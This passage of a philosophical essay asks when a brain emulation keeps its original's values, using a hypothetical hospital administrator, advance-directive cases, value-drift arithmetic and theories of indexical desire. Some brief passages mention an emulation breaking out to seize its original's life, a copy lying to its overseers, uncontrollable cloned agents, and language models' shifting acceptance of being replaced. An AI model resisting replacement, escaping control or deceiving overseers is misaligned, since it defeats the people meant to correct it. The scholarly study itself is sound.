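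The original may also disapprove of an accurate copy. Suppose the scan is excellent, and the copy reads the newspaper coverage before the infection figures and hints that the new wing should be named after Mara. Mara is appalled and says the technicians made a mistake, but colleagues who have worked with her for fifteen years think the copy is remarkably like her.

The standard requires a properly informed verdict, so Mara should see her own emails about the new wing. She might laugh and accept the copy. She might also say that the copy is exactly like her, that she hadn't realised how vain she was, and that she doesn't want anyone that vain running a hospital. In that case, better information would have made her less favourable to an accurate copy. Carlsmith describes a similar reaction in someone who feels passionately about a cause until she learns that her passion came from a desire to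 impress.

Someone who accepts Frankfurt's or Watson's view could answer that vanity was never one of Mara's values, so an accurate copy of her values would leave it out. This answer would defend the standard against the example if she had always disowned her vanity. But until she read the emails, she wanted recognition and thought it a fair reward for good work. She disowned that desire only afterwards, so her verdict reflects a change in her values as well as a fact about the copy.

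It seems more accurate, then, to treat the original's hypothetical approval as a standard for acceptable change. That standard may be right for someone who mainly wants to avoid leaving a successor she would be ashamed of. Whether it matters how the copy became patient is a separate question.

### The copy's opinion of itself

If Mara is dead, the board will be tempted to ask the copy instead, because it has her memories and is always available. The copy might say that it has examined itself carefully and is still Mara in every way that matters.

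A respondent in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues explained why an emulation's own reaction is weak evidence. A faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving this way would keep expressing enthusiasm "by definition of faithful emulation". A faithful emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to learn what it was, unless the person had already come to terms with the possibility. In both cases the reaction mainly reflects what the original thought about emulation.

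An unfaithful copy may be as satisfied with its values as a faithful one, because it judges them by the values it now has. Suppose a copy that had kept Mara's values would say so 95 per cent of the time, and a copy that had lost some of them would still claim to have kept them 90 per cent of the time. If the board began by thinking the chances even, the copy's assurance should raise its confidence that the values were kept to only 51 per cent. A copy's report that something was wrong would be more informative, and on the same invented figures it should lower the board's confidence to 33 per cent. But the board would be wrong to lower its confidence this way if Mara had been a sceptic about emulation, since a faithful copy of her would complain too.

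The same problem arises in ordinary life. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, Wyeth remarked that people usually endorse how their values change. A commenter replied that this endorsement was about 70 per cent tautology, since people value what they currently value, and about 20 per cent a habit of justifying past decisions. Only the remaining 10 per cent reflected real consistency, in which the earlier self would also have judged the later values better. The percentages are off-the-cuff guesses, but the distinction is a good one. A copy that had come to think deception harmless wouldn't be troubled by the change.

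Technicians might try to get around this by restoring the copy to the moment of the scan, telling it how it later behaved, and recording its judgment in place of Mara's. This could detect changes that happened after the scan, but not errors in the scan itself, because the restored copy would have the same errors. If the reconstruction had removed Mara's dislike of flattery, both the restored copy and the later one would lack it, so the restored copy wouldn't object to its absence.

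The commenter's test lets the earlier self decide, which isn't obviously right either. The commenter pointed out that Wyeth at four or five would have wanted the adult Wyeth to spend far more of his money on sweets and toys. Wyeth answered that minds are more stable once they mature, and that he wasn't sure children are complete agents. That may justify setting aside a five-year-old's objections, but it doesn't settle whose opinion should prevail when both selves are competent adults.

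### Earlier selves who tried to decide

Derek Parfit described such a conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and tells her that if he loses them, she should believe that he has ceased to exist and regard the older man as his corrupted later self.

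Suppose that in middle age he does ask her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might understandably feel bound to the young man and feel that the older one can't release her from the promise. Many readers sympathize with her. Before the scan, Mara could make a similar arrangement by telling the board never to let her copy hide a deficit, however good its reasons sound.

The young man's disapproval shows which values he regards as essential, since he would presumably forgive his older self for going bald or losing interest in poetry. But he disapproves without knowing what he will learn over the next twenty years. Perhaps the older man has watched a neighbour give away his land and seen moneylenders take it from the peasants within a year. The hypothetical approval standard would require someone to tell the young man this before he judged, and he might then let his wife sign.

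Laws on advance directives raise the question more practically. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed painting and mystery novels, although she seemed to turn the pages at random. Dworkin imagines that, while still fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He then imagines that she has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

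Dworkin thinks doctors should respect the document. He distinguishes a person's experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from her critical interests, which concern what would make her life as a whole good. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the view she formed earlier stands.

Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), arguing that people who sign such documents often know little about what dementia is like, and may picture a misery that Margo doesn't feel. Unlike a competent patient, Margo can't reconsider her decision in light of new information. Dresser would give much more weight to the present interests of Margo, who appears to like being alive. She also raised the possibility that dementia leaves so little psychological continuity that the earlier woman has no special claim to decide for the later one.

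Dresser's doubts about information apply strongly to any approval Mara gives before the scan, since nobody has ever been an emulation and could tell her what it is like. Dworkin's argument supports giving her less authority over her copy than it may seem to, because it relies on Margo having lost the ability to form new critical interests. A working copy of Mara would be a competent adult with opinions about its whole life, and Dworkin accepts that a competent person may change her mind. The board could still refuse to give the copy her budget on the grounds that she would have disapproved. That would be a decision about a job, which is much easier to defend than letting her disapproval decide whether the copy lived.

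Both of those examples are partly imaginary, but doctors in the Netherlands once had to ask a real patient this sort of question. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted deep in his brain to stimulate it. With the stimulation on, he could move well, but he became manic, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts. Drugs didn't control the mania. With the stimulation off, his judgement returned, but he was bedridden.

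His doctors could find no stimulation setting that kept his body working without making him manic. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, lucid but with a body that barely worked, or in a psychiatric ward with it on. They asked him to choose while it was off, when he was competent to decide. He chose to have it on, and they arranged his committal to a psychiatric hospital.

This is about as close as medicine has come to asking an original about a changed version of himself. The patient had already lived in both conditions, which Mara couldn't have done before her scan. His answer seems to deserve respect, and his doctors were surely right to ask him with the stimulation off. But his answer doesn't show that the manic man had the same values as the man who agreed to become him, or that the manic man should control a bank account. The patient was choosing between two bad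 options and had a very good reason to want to walk. Mara's consent would be just as hard to interpret if she were dying when she gave it and the scan were her only hope.

### Choosing for someone who will want other things

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that we can't make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one we would like best. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. People who have accepted say they love it, but nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and becoming one changes what a person wants. Someone who finds drinking blood disgusting can't tell whether to trust that disgust or her future enthusiasm. Paul suggests that she may have to decide whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be.

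Mara is in this position when she decides whether to be scanned. Testimony from happy emulations wouldn't settle the decision for her, for the same reason that the copy's testimony about itself shouldn't settle anything for the board. Wanting to find out what she would become might be a good reason for her to go ahead, but it would be an odd reason for anyone else to trust the copy with money. The board is in a better position than Mara because it can study what the copy does without knowing what being an emulation is like.

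Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful about choosing rationally in such cases. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should weight and combine the values of her past, present and future selves, then choose the option that scores best on the combined scale. On his view, people have considerable freedom in setting the weights.

Suppose Mara, before the scan, is deciding whether her copy should have full control of the budget or work under her deputy's supervision. She expects the copy to care more about prestige than she does. By her own values, full control scores 4 and supervision scores 6. By the copy's values, she expects, they score 9 and 2. If she gives her own values a weight of w and the copy's the rest, full control comes out ahead when

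4w + 9(1 − w) > 6w + 2(1 − w),

which is true whenever w is below about 0.78. Pettigrew's theory concerns the later selves of one person, so Mara would first have to decide whether the copy counts as one of hers. If she thinks it does, she could give her own present values three-quarters of the weight and still approve of full control, even though those values favour supervision. The board would see her signature on the form and might never learn that she had let the copy's values tip the balance.

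## Must the emulation stay within the paths the original might have taken?

Mara might have come to care more about prestige even if nobody had scanned her brain. Some administrators do as retirement approaches and they start to wonder who will remember them. So if her copy changes in the same way, the board can't conclude that the technicians made a mistake. The range-of-paths standard allows for this by comparing the copy's later life with the lives Mara could have gone on to lead, not only with Mara on the day of the scan.

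### Noise and chaos in the brain

The idea comes from an engineering problem. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states eventually lead to very different ones. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a circuit of only three neurons can be chaotic, so a human brain very plausibly is too. Every scan contains some error, and even a tiny error would eventually make the copy diverge from the original.

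Brains are also noisy, so the same stimulus can produce different patterns of firing on different occasions. Because people think coherently despite this noise, Sandberg and Bostrom propose a less strict test. The model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, and the copy should behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise. In practice, nobody could then tell the copy's path from one the original might have taken.

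Very small disturbances can affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. Emulation is feasible only if most such details can be ignored at some scale, as in a laser, where engineers can predict the beam without following every atom. In turbulent water, small details continue to affect the larger flow, and Sandberg and Bostrom say emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like that at every scale.

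Suppose technicians start two runs of a perfect copy of Mara from the same saved state, using different random numbers to simulate the brain's noise. One run decides to take the stairs and meets a nurse who is furious that the laundry has been outsourced, while the other takes the lift. A year later they have different friends and perhaps different views on outsourcing, but neither is faulty. Wyeth warned in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that an emulation would have to keep studying its original to keep understanding her goals, which matters for his plan because it needs the two to stay aligned. Under the range-of-paths standard, however, growing apart from the living Mara is not in itself a fault, because her life after the scan is also only one of the courses open to her.

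Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, makes a similar point about copying a slot machine. An exact physical duplicate would pay out whenever the original did, so the original would no longer be unpredictable to the duplicate's owner. A more faithful copy might produce its own results, governed by chance in the same way as the original's.

Shores also worries that neural noise may be "wild", a term he takes from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. In wild randomness, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, and each event goes on affecting later ones at unpredictable intervals. If neural noise is like this, even a perfect copy might become a different person. His evidence is that brain activity shows 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. That supports the claim that events have lasting effects, but noise can have this pattern without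 producing many extreme events. And if Mara's noise really were wild, her own future would be just as unpredictable as the copy's. The copy could still meet the standard, but the board would have less reason to trust either of them.

### Possible courses and probable ones

"Within the range" can mean two things. On the possibility reading, the copy must follow a course Mara could have followed. On the probability reading, each course must also be about as likely for the copy as it would have been for her.

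Suppose Mara has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning ruthless over the next ten years, and a fault in the scan has given her copy a 1 in 10 chance. Whether the copy turns ruthless or stays decent, its life is one Mara might have led, so it passes on the possibility reading either way. Yet the copy is a thousand times more likely than Mara to turn ruthless, which is a risk the board should fear.

The fault shows up under the probability reading. The distance measure from the same-choices standard can also be applied to whole lives instead of single choices, and by that measure this copy is at least 0.0999 from Mara.

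The board will see only one life, but it can still use that life to judge whether the copy is faulty. A ruthless turn is 1,000 times more probable if the copy is faulty than if it is sound. If the board began by giving this fault a 1 per cent chance, it should raise that to about 91 per cent after seeing such a turn. Ten years of good conduct should lower it only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, because even a faulty copy would probably have behaved well.

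More runs would give stronger evidence. If technicians started fifty copies from the same saved state and all fifty stayed decent for ten simulated years, a faulty scan would have had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing that result. The technicians would need a convincing simulated hospital, and they would be keeping fifty people, or something like people, in it for a simulated decade. Bradley and Saad would also ask what happened to the copies afterwards.

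Mara's own probabilities are harder to find out because she has only one life. The board could look at 10,000 administrators with similar records and count how many turned ruthless, but Mara may be more or less likely to do so than the average administrator. If her real chance were 1 in 100, a ruthless turn would favour the hypothesis that the emulation is faulty by a factor of only 10.

The roadmap's phrase about the same noise suggests a way round this in principle. If technicians could record every random event in Mara's brain and feed the same events to the copy, they could compare the two directly. But nobody knows how to make such a recording.

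### How a small bias adds up

Over a long enough period, a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's noise may still leave the range of paths the original might have taken, because consistent errors add up while noise partly cancels itself out.

Suppose a number represents how much weight Mara gives to prestige. Each month it moves up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The copy's number varies in the same way, but a small fault also raises it by 0.1 a month. After n months, the random changes have a combined standard deviation of √n, and the fault has raised the copy's number by 0.1n.

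| Months since the scan | Spread from noise | Shift from bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

After one month, the bias is a tenth of the noise and practically invisible. After 100 months, a little over eight years, the two are equal, so a typical faulty copy has moved as far as the original Mara would have only in a fairly unusual case. After 10,000 months, the bias is ten times the noise, and there is almost no chance that Mara would have ended up there. That is about 833 years, far longer than she could live, but a copy running a hundred times faster than a human would get through that much experience in just over eight years.

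So the error has to be small compared with the noise over the whole period the board plans to run the copy, not just from one moment to the next. In this model, the monthly bias has to be well below 1/√n for a run of n months, which is about 0.09 for ten years and 0.01 for 10,000 months.

Long-lasting effects of the kind Shores describes would widen Mara's range. If a month that pushes her towards prestige makes similar pushes more likely for years afterwards, the noise cancels out less. In one standard model of persistent noise, the spread might grow as n to the power of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The same bias would then take 10,000 months to match the spread. This should not reassure the board, because the bias is just as large and only harder to notice.

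Something might also hold values in place. Suppose that each month the number moves a fraction k of the way back towards Mara's normal level. Under a steady push of b a month, the shift settles at b/k and the spread at 1/√(k(2 − k)). With a push of 0.1 and a pull of 5 per cent, the shift never exceeds 2 and the spread settles at about 3.2, so the faulty copy stays well inside Mara's range for as long as it runs. With the same push and a pull of 1 per cent, the shift approaches 10 and the spread about 7. In this model, a push of 0.1 requires a pull of more than about 2 per cent a month to keep the shift smaller than the spread.

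A fault could also weaken the pull toward the set point, or move the set point. And some of what steadies Mara may be outside her brain. If her mother rings every Sunday and makes fun of important people, a scan of Mara's brain won't reproduce those calls.

### How far people's values move

Long-term surveys give some idea of how strong the pull is in ordinary people. Most use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, from which Feygin and colleagues took their ten types of value. Participants rate how important various ideals are to them, and researchers look at which ones they rate highest.

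Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. They compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and at the end, using a correlation that is 1 if the order stayed the same and 0 if the two orders were unrelated. The average was 0.61. A quarter of the participants scored below 0.47. One person scored −0.97, an almost complete reversal, though careless answering could produce that as well as a real change in values. The rankings were least stable among people born between 1980 and 1992, who averaged 0.48, and most stable among baby boomers, who averaged 0.64.

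For each value, Leijen and colleagues also measured how well people kept their position relative to everyone else. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. If each survey's answers had depended only on those in the survey before, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.02 after six steps. Most of the movement between surveys must therefore have been temporary, and some of it was probably inconsistent answering. People seem to fluctuate around individual set points that move slowly.

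Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found much the same in Germany. Researchers surveyed one of their samples, 242 people from the peace movement, from an average age of 28 to 46. Over 40 per cent of the variation in their answers was within individuals, but steady personal trends accounted for only about 3 to 5 per cent. The importance of conservation values, such as social order and respect for tradition, rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. Openness to change dipped in the participants' thirties and then returned to its starting level.

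The people in these samples may be steadier than most, since they kept answering questionnaires for over a decade. To reduce that problem, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, 2024) used a much larger part of the same Dutch panel, including people who had answered only once or twice. Among 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70, they still found that values changed throughout adulthood, and more so in younger people.

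Values also tend to recover from shocks. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes a study of Finnish adolescents who valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and soon returned to their earlier level. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* reports a similar pattern. The importance astronauts gave to power and pleasure rose during the missions and then declined, while the importance they gave to benevolence fell and then rose. But Mara's copy may not recover in the same way, because astronauts know they are going home and the copy won't be going home.

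All this suggests that a middle-aged Mara's general priorities would probably not have changed much in ten years, and that a copy whose priorities reversed would deserve investigation. We can't use the surveys to estimate how likely she was to turn ruthless, because they don't measure anything like that. Someone can rate honesty highly every year and still start stealing in the ninth. Psychologists also can't say much about how a particular event would have changed her. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, describe the known effects of life events on personality as "unsystematic, tenuous, and difficult to replicate", and personality has been studied more than values have.

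The board could ask Mara before the scan how she expects to change, but she may predict too narrow a range. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They would also overpay for a future chance to enjoy something they liked at the time.

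If people of 40 report much more change over the past decade than people of 30 predict for the next one, at least one group must be wrong, and it could be either. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the evidence relied on people's memories of their former selves instead of measurements of actual change. Memory may exaggerate how different someone used to be. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* suggests another explanation. In its experiments, adults aged 18 to 40 said that they had become more open and outgoing but didn't expect to become more so, which roughly matches how those traits develop with age. The Dutch data also fit the idea that older people who predict little change are often right. Mara's forecast is therefore useful, but the board should allow for more change than she expects, especially if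 she is young.

### Strokes, sects and other possible paths

A more basic objection to the standard is that some of the paths Mara's life could take are terrible and have nothing to do with what she cares about. A stroke could destroy part of her frontal lobe and leave her like EVR, the accountant who reasoned well but ruined himself. A charismatic preacher could draw her into a sect that teaches its members to lie to outsiders. A copy that had the same probability as Mara of undergoing equivalent changes would meet the standard, even on the probability reading, yet nobody would say after the simulated stroke that it still had her values.

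A defender could answer that the board accepted these risks when it hired Mara, so a copy with the same risks is no worse an appointment. That is a fair point about whom to hire, but the board would have removed Mara after the stroke, and would not have felt obliged to say that she was still as devoted to patients. If the copy meets the standard, the board knows that it is as good a choice as Mara was on the day of the scan, but not whether it has her values later.

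The standard can also be too strict. Technicians probably won't model the blood vessels in Mara's brain, so her copy can't have a stroke. If she had a 1 in 50 chance of a stroke that would change her character, the copy's probabilities differ from hers by at least 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.01, the copy fails because it lacks her risk of stroke.

The obvious fix is to exclude the paths that have the wrong sort of cause, for both Mara and the copy, and compare only the remaining paths. The board then needs a way to tell which causes are the wrong sort.

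### Does the history of a value matter?

Philosophers of autonomy have worked on a similar problem. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann is devoted to philosophy and works at it all day because of values she formed for herself over the years. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up as hard-working as Ann and wholeheartedly endorses her new life.

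Mele thinks Beth is less autonomous than Ann, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to examine her values and decide what to do about them, and she has no practical way to shed the values they implanted. On Frankfurt's account, the two would be equally autonomous, because autonomy depends only on how a person's mind is arranged now. On a historical account like Mele's, two people with identical values can differ in whether those values are their own.

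This sorts many of Mara's possible futures sensibly. A stroke bypasses her judgement, and so does a technician who edits her copy's file. Forty evenings on the children's ward don't bypass it, because she can think about what she sees there and decide how much it should matter.

But Mele's account might seem to rule out the copy's values, because technicians installed them all in an afternoon. The best reply is that the copy, unlike Beth before her brainwashing, had no earlier values to override. The copied values also have a respectable history in Mara's own life. To use that reply, the board has to treat her life and the copy's as a single history, which it can do without deciding whether they are the same person. A scanning error that removed her dislike of flattery would then count as a bypass, because she would have lost something she valued without having any say.

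John Christman's test, from *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), gives the person more authority. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to that process, provided she reasons without self-deception and is free of influences that hinder reflection. Under the last condition, Mara's lack of resistance doesn't count if the sect has kept her awake for a week and away from her friends, even if she goes along happily.

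The slow bias towards prestige is a harder case. If the copy learned that a rounding error was making it vainer every month, it would presumably object, as Mara would have. But in ordinary life, people's values also change from causes that aren't reasons. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* reports that between the ages of 18 and 75, older people tend to care more about conservation values and less about openness to change. Some of that difference may come from experience, and some may come from getting tired. If Mara would resist every change she hadn't been given a good reason for, the test would exclude many changes that everybody goes through. If she would accept the effects of ageing but reject those of the rounding error, the board might wonder what the difference is, other than that people are used to ageing.

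Christman's test also makes the original's approval relevant again, though in a more manageable form. Mara only has to judge ways of changing, which she knows something about, rather than a strange future person. Before the scan, she could write down that she is content for arguments, friendships and grief to change her copy, and that the board should suspend the copy if a change turns out to come from damage, an edit or a month of isolation. Her list will have gaps, and she may regret parts of it, but it would give the technicians something definite to look for.

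### Growing in small steps

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes a different test in *When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?* (2012). Roughly, a later mind is a version of an earlier one if it grew out of it smoothly, through changes that the mind could comprehend as they happened. This would allow an emulation to go far beyond any human life. Mara could not have developed the interests of a thousand-year-old administrator, so a copy with those interests would fail a strict range-of-paths standard. It might pass Goertzel's test if it understood each step.

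Requiring values to change smoothly rules out the stroke and Beth's night with the brainwashers, but it also rules out some changes that people regard as their own. A man whose daughter dies may care about different things by the end of the week, and the trader who gave away his money after a religious conversion may have changed his mind in an hour. The requirement also allows a bias of 0.1 a month, because that change is smooth. Indoctrination is often gradual too, and competent recruiters make each step seem reasonable after the last.

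The demand for comprehension is meant to exclude such cases. How much it excludes depends on whether people know why they are changing, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can explain attitudes they never held. A copy drifting towards prestige because of a rounding error could give a sensible reason for every step without suspecting the error. It might say in March that donors like a handsome entrance and in June that good surgeons do too.

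Goertzel's idea works better as a rule for running an emulation than as a definition of when its values are preserved. If technicians limit how fast the copy can change, and check that it and its overseers can explain each change, they have time to notice a fault. They should keep a record of the copy as it was at the scan and compare the current version with that record, because comparing each month only with the month before would miss the slow bias.

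### Which changes feel like losing someone

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked ordinary people whether losing or changing various mental traits, for example through a brain transplant or a pill, would make someone a different person. Participants thought that moral traits such as honesty and compassion mattered more to identity than memories, tastes or perceptual abilities.

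The two then studied real families in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), questioning 248 relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or ALS, which mainly affects movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages social and moral behaviour, were the most likely to feel that the patient had become a stranger. Change in moral character was the strongest predictor of that feeling, while memory loss alone had little effect.

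If Mara's colleagues think the same way, they will forgive a copy that forgets their birthdays much more readily than one that lies to them. That supports giving moral changes more weight than other changes when measuring how far a copy has diverged from the original. Neither the roadmap's success levels nor the distance formula does this.

But the direction of a change also affects people's judgements. Kevin Tobia tested this in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), named after the railway foreman whose character reportedly changed for the worse in 1848 after an iron rod went through his head. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after such an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. The damage was the same in both stories, but participants were more inclined to think the man who became cruel was no longer the same person.

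Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that studies like these don't measure beliefs about identity. When people say that Grandfather isn't the same person, they mean that he has changed a great deal, and they still expect him to be married to Grandmother. This criticism matters little to the board, which is asking about Mara's values, not her identity.

Tobia's result is more awkward for the board because it suggests that people judge whether a change is legitimate partly by whether they like it. They may accept a welcome change whatever caused it, and blame an unwelcome one on the technicians even if Mara would have changed the same way herself. If a rounding error makes the copy gentler with junior staff, her colleagues will probably say she was always like that underneath. The technicians should still find the fault, because it may next make the copy less honest about money.

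## What happens to values that refer to oneself?

Even a perfect copy of Mara could come into conflict with her over her house. On the morning of the scan she thinks, "I want to keep my home." If the scan leaves her alive, two people have that thought by the evening. The copy remembers choosing the house and planting the pear tree. It could live there in a robotic body, or rent the house out and spend the income on computing time. But the house has only one deed, and whoever holds it can sell the house even if the other wants to keep it.

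Mara and the copy could give the same answers to every questionnaire, disown the same bad habits on reflection, and still be rivals for the house. Mara would find the copy easier to live with if a bad scan had made it indifferent to the house.

### The rule and the target

The claim that the copy still has Mara's wish to keep her house could mean two things. On the rule reading, each of them looks after her own home. On the target reading, both try to make sure that Mara keeps the house, because the wish was about her when the technicians scanned her brain.

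On the rule reading, Mara and the copy each want to end up with the house themselves, but at most one of them can. On the target reading, both want Mara to end up with it, so their wants don't conflict.

Philosophers usually describe a desire by the state of the world that would satisfy it. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that this leaves something out. He imagines two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, who know every fact about their world except which of them is which. Both like their world exactly as it is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but he wouldn't want the world to be any different. Lewis concludes that people desire to have certain properties, such as being healthy. On this view, Mara and the copy want exactly the same thing, which is to be someone who keeps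 her home.

Lewis also discusses Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to that belief. Lewis says the two then believe the same thing, although Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. Lewis wants an account of belief and desire to describe states of the head, because those states cause behaviour. A brain scan copies them too, so an accurate scan would keep the rule unless somebody interfered, while keeping the target would take extra work.

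The copy may be in Heimson's position when it wakes up believing that it owns a house. It might drop part of its claim once a lawyer explained whose name was on the deed. But Mara wouldn't stop wanting her home if a court gave it to somebody else, and the copy probably wouldn't either.

David Kaplan, in *Demonstratives* (1989), makes a similar distinction about language. The word "I" follows a fixed rule: it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Kaplan calls this rule the word's character, and what someone says with the word on a particular occasion its content. He imagines raising identical twins, Castor and Pollux, in identical conditions and correcting their brains whenever they begin to differ. Each twin says, "My brother was born before I was." They are in the same mental state, but they contradict each other, and only Castor is right. Kaplan says the twins believe different things,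 whereas Lewis would say they believe the same thing. For the board, this is mostly a dispute about words, since both accounts allow two minds in the same state to have conflicting aims.

The difference affects behaviour, as in an example Kaplan takes from the philosopher John Perry. If you and I each think "a bear is about to attack me", we both curl up and keep still. If we both think that the bear is about to attack me, I curl up and you run for help. A copy that kept the rule would defend its own home as Mara defends hers, while a copy that kept the target would act for Mara, as you act for me when you run for help.

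Most of what the board values in Mara doesn't raise this problem. She wants the hospital to treat its patients, and they are the same patients whether she or the copy wants this.

### Four standards, two readings

For the house, though, the choice of reading reverses most of the verdicts.

| Standard | Copy that wants the house for itself | Copy that wants Mara to have the house |
|---|---|---|
| Same choices | Passes by the rule, fails by the target | Fails by the rule, passes by the target |
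| Reflective endorsement | Passes by the rule, fails by the target | Fails by the rule, passes by the target |
| Hypothetical approval | Mara probably refuses | Mara probably accepts |
| Range of paths | Passes by the rule, fails by the target | Doubtful by the rule, passes by the target |

Under the same-choices standard, the result depends on how the testers word the options, even if Mara and her self-interested copy don't change between tests. If the options are "keep the house" and "let the other one have it", both choose to keep it, and the distance between them is 0. If the options are "Mara gets the house" and "the copy gets the house", they choose differently, and the distance is 1.

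The wording of a value matters in the same way when Mara and her emulation reflect on it. Both may accept "I should look after what is mine" however long they think about it, and still disagree about whether Mara should have the house. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) compares such agents to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". The nationalists could go to war with each other despite sharing that principle. Reflection might also end the dispute, if both decided that it was arbitrary to favour oneself over someone with the same memories and agreed to toss a coin. But Mara already has the deed, so she has less reason to suggest this.

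If a cousin had claimed the house, Mara would have hired a lawyer, so a copy that hires one is acting as she might well have acted, judged by the rule. Judged by the target, the copy is trying to take Mara's house from her, which she herself would almost certainly never have done. It is harder to say whether Mara might have become like the copy that gives way. Some people do come to put another person's interests ahead of their own, but Mara had shown no sign of it.

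Mara decides whether to accept the copy, whichever reading the board prefers. She might well refuse one that was suing her, even if she would have sued in its position. She would be more likely to accept one whose self-concern the technicians had redirected, so that "my home" in its thoughts meant Mara's home. By the rule, they would have changed one of her strongest values, and she would have approved the change.

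Mara might answer differently before the scan. A comment under Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, either the original or the copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. The egoist expects to become both, so she wants the chooser to pick the two units. But the chooser will still be an egoist after the copying and will take the one unit for itself. The egoist therefore has a reason to change her self-concern before she is copied. By this reasoning, Mara should want her copy to give her interests the same weight as its own, and she should want to become someone who does the same for the copy.

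### Re-centring

Wyeth, whose case for emulation depends on the copy and the original staying on good terms, discusses this difficulty in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. He expects any agent that can reason about itself to form values about itself. For example, he wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and he wouldn't be satisfied just because somebody solved them. So he thinks it must be possible to "re-center" a person's values on the emulation. If the emulation proves a theorem, Wyeth has to be able to count that as being involved himself. He thinks he could "to a substantial degree", though he admits that the question is slippery.

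He says re-centring can fail for people whose values are highly indexical, meaning that they depend on being one specific person in a specific place and time. Wei Dai asked him about people who want to be powerful or clever themselves and have no interest in a copy that is. At the other extreme, Wyeth describes a completely selfless altruist, whom an emulation would suit very well, though an emulation of an altruistic friend might do just as well. Mara is somewhere in between. She would be pleased if the copy balanced the hospital's accounts, but if it went to her mother's ninetieth birthday in her place, she would feel that she had missed it.

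Even when re-centring succeeds, two people may still claim the same life. Wyeth mentions an emulation whose original forces it to work for nothing. It breaks out to steal the original's life, which it sees as taking back its own. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) states a related result, that if someone mistakenly clones a self-interested agent, neither of the two can perfectly control the other. Wyeth's strong upload sufficiency concerns keeping the target, and he expects it to hold for people who would be sentimental enough about their originals.

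Technicians might try to redirect the copy's self-concern by editing the copy. Dai points out that people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so they must come to care about themselves in some other way. A commenter compares this to a number that gives the location of some data in a computer's own files. On another computer, the same number leads to different data. Technicians would have to find whatever works like that number in Mara's brain and make it refer to someone outside the copy, and nobody knows how to do that.

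Some evidence from language models suggests that a system's self-concern can be redirected. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, with no preferences included. Models that learned to identify with their own parameters accepted replacement by an identical system 74 per cent of the time, up from 47 per cent before training, and by an unrelated system 18 per cent of the time, down from 58 per cent. These figures come from the models' answers to invented scenarios, which are weak evidence about human brains.

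Even if technicians could redirect all of the copy's self-concern to Mara, the board shouldn't want them to. Mara's honesty is partly a wish not to be a liar herself. If technicians redirected that wish, the copy would want Mara not to be a liar, and it might lie to the board to save her from having to. The board needs the copy's wish for honesty to be about the copy's own conduct, even if Mara would prefer its wish about the house to still be about her.

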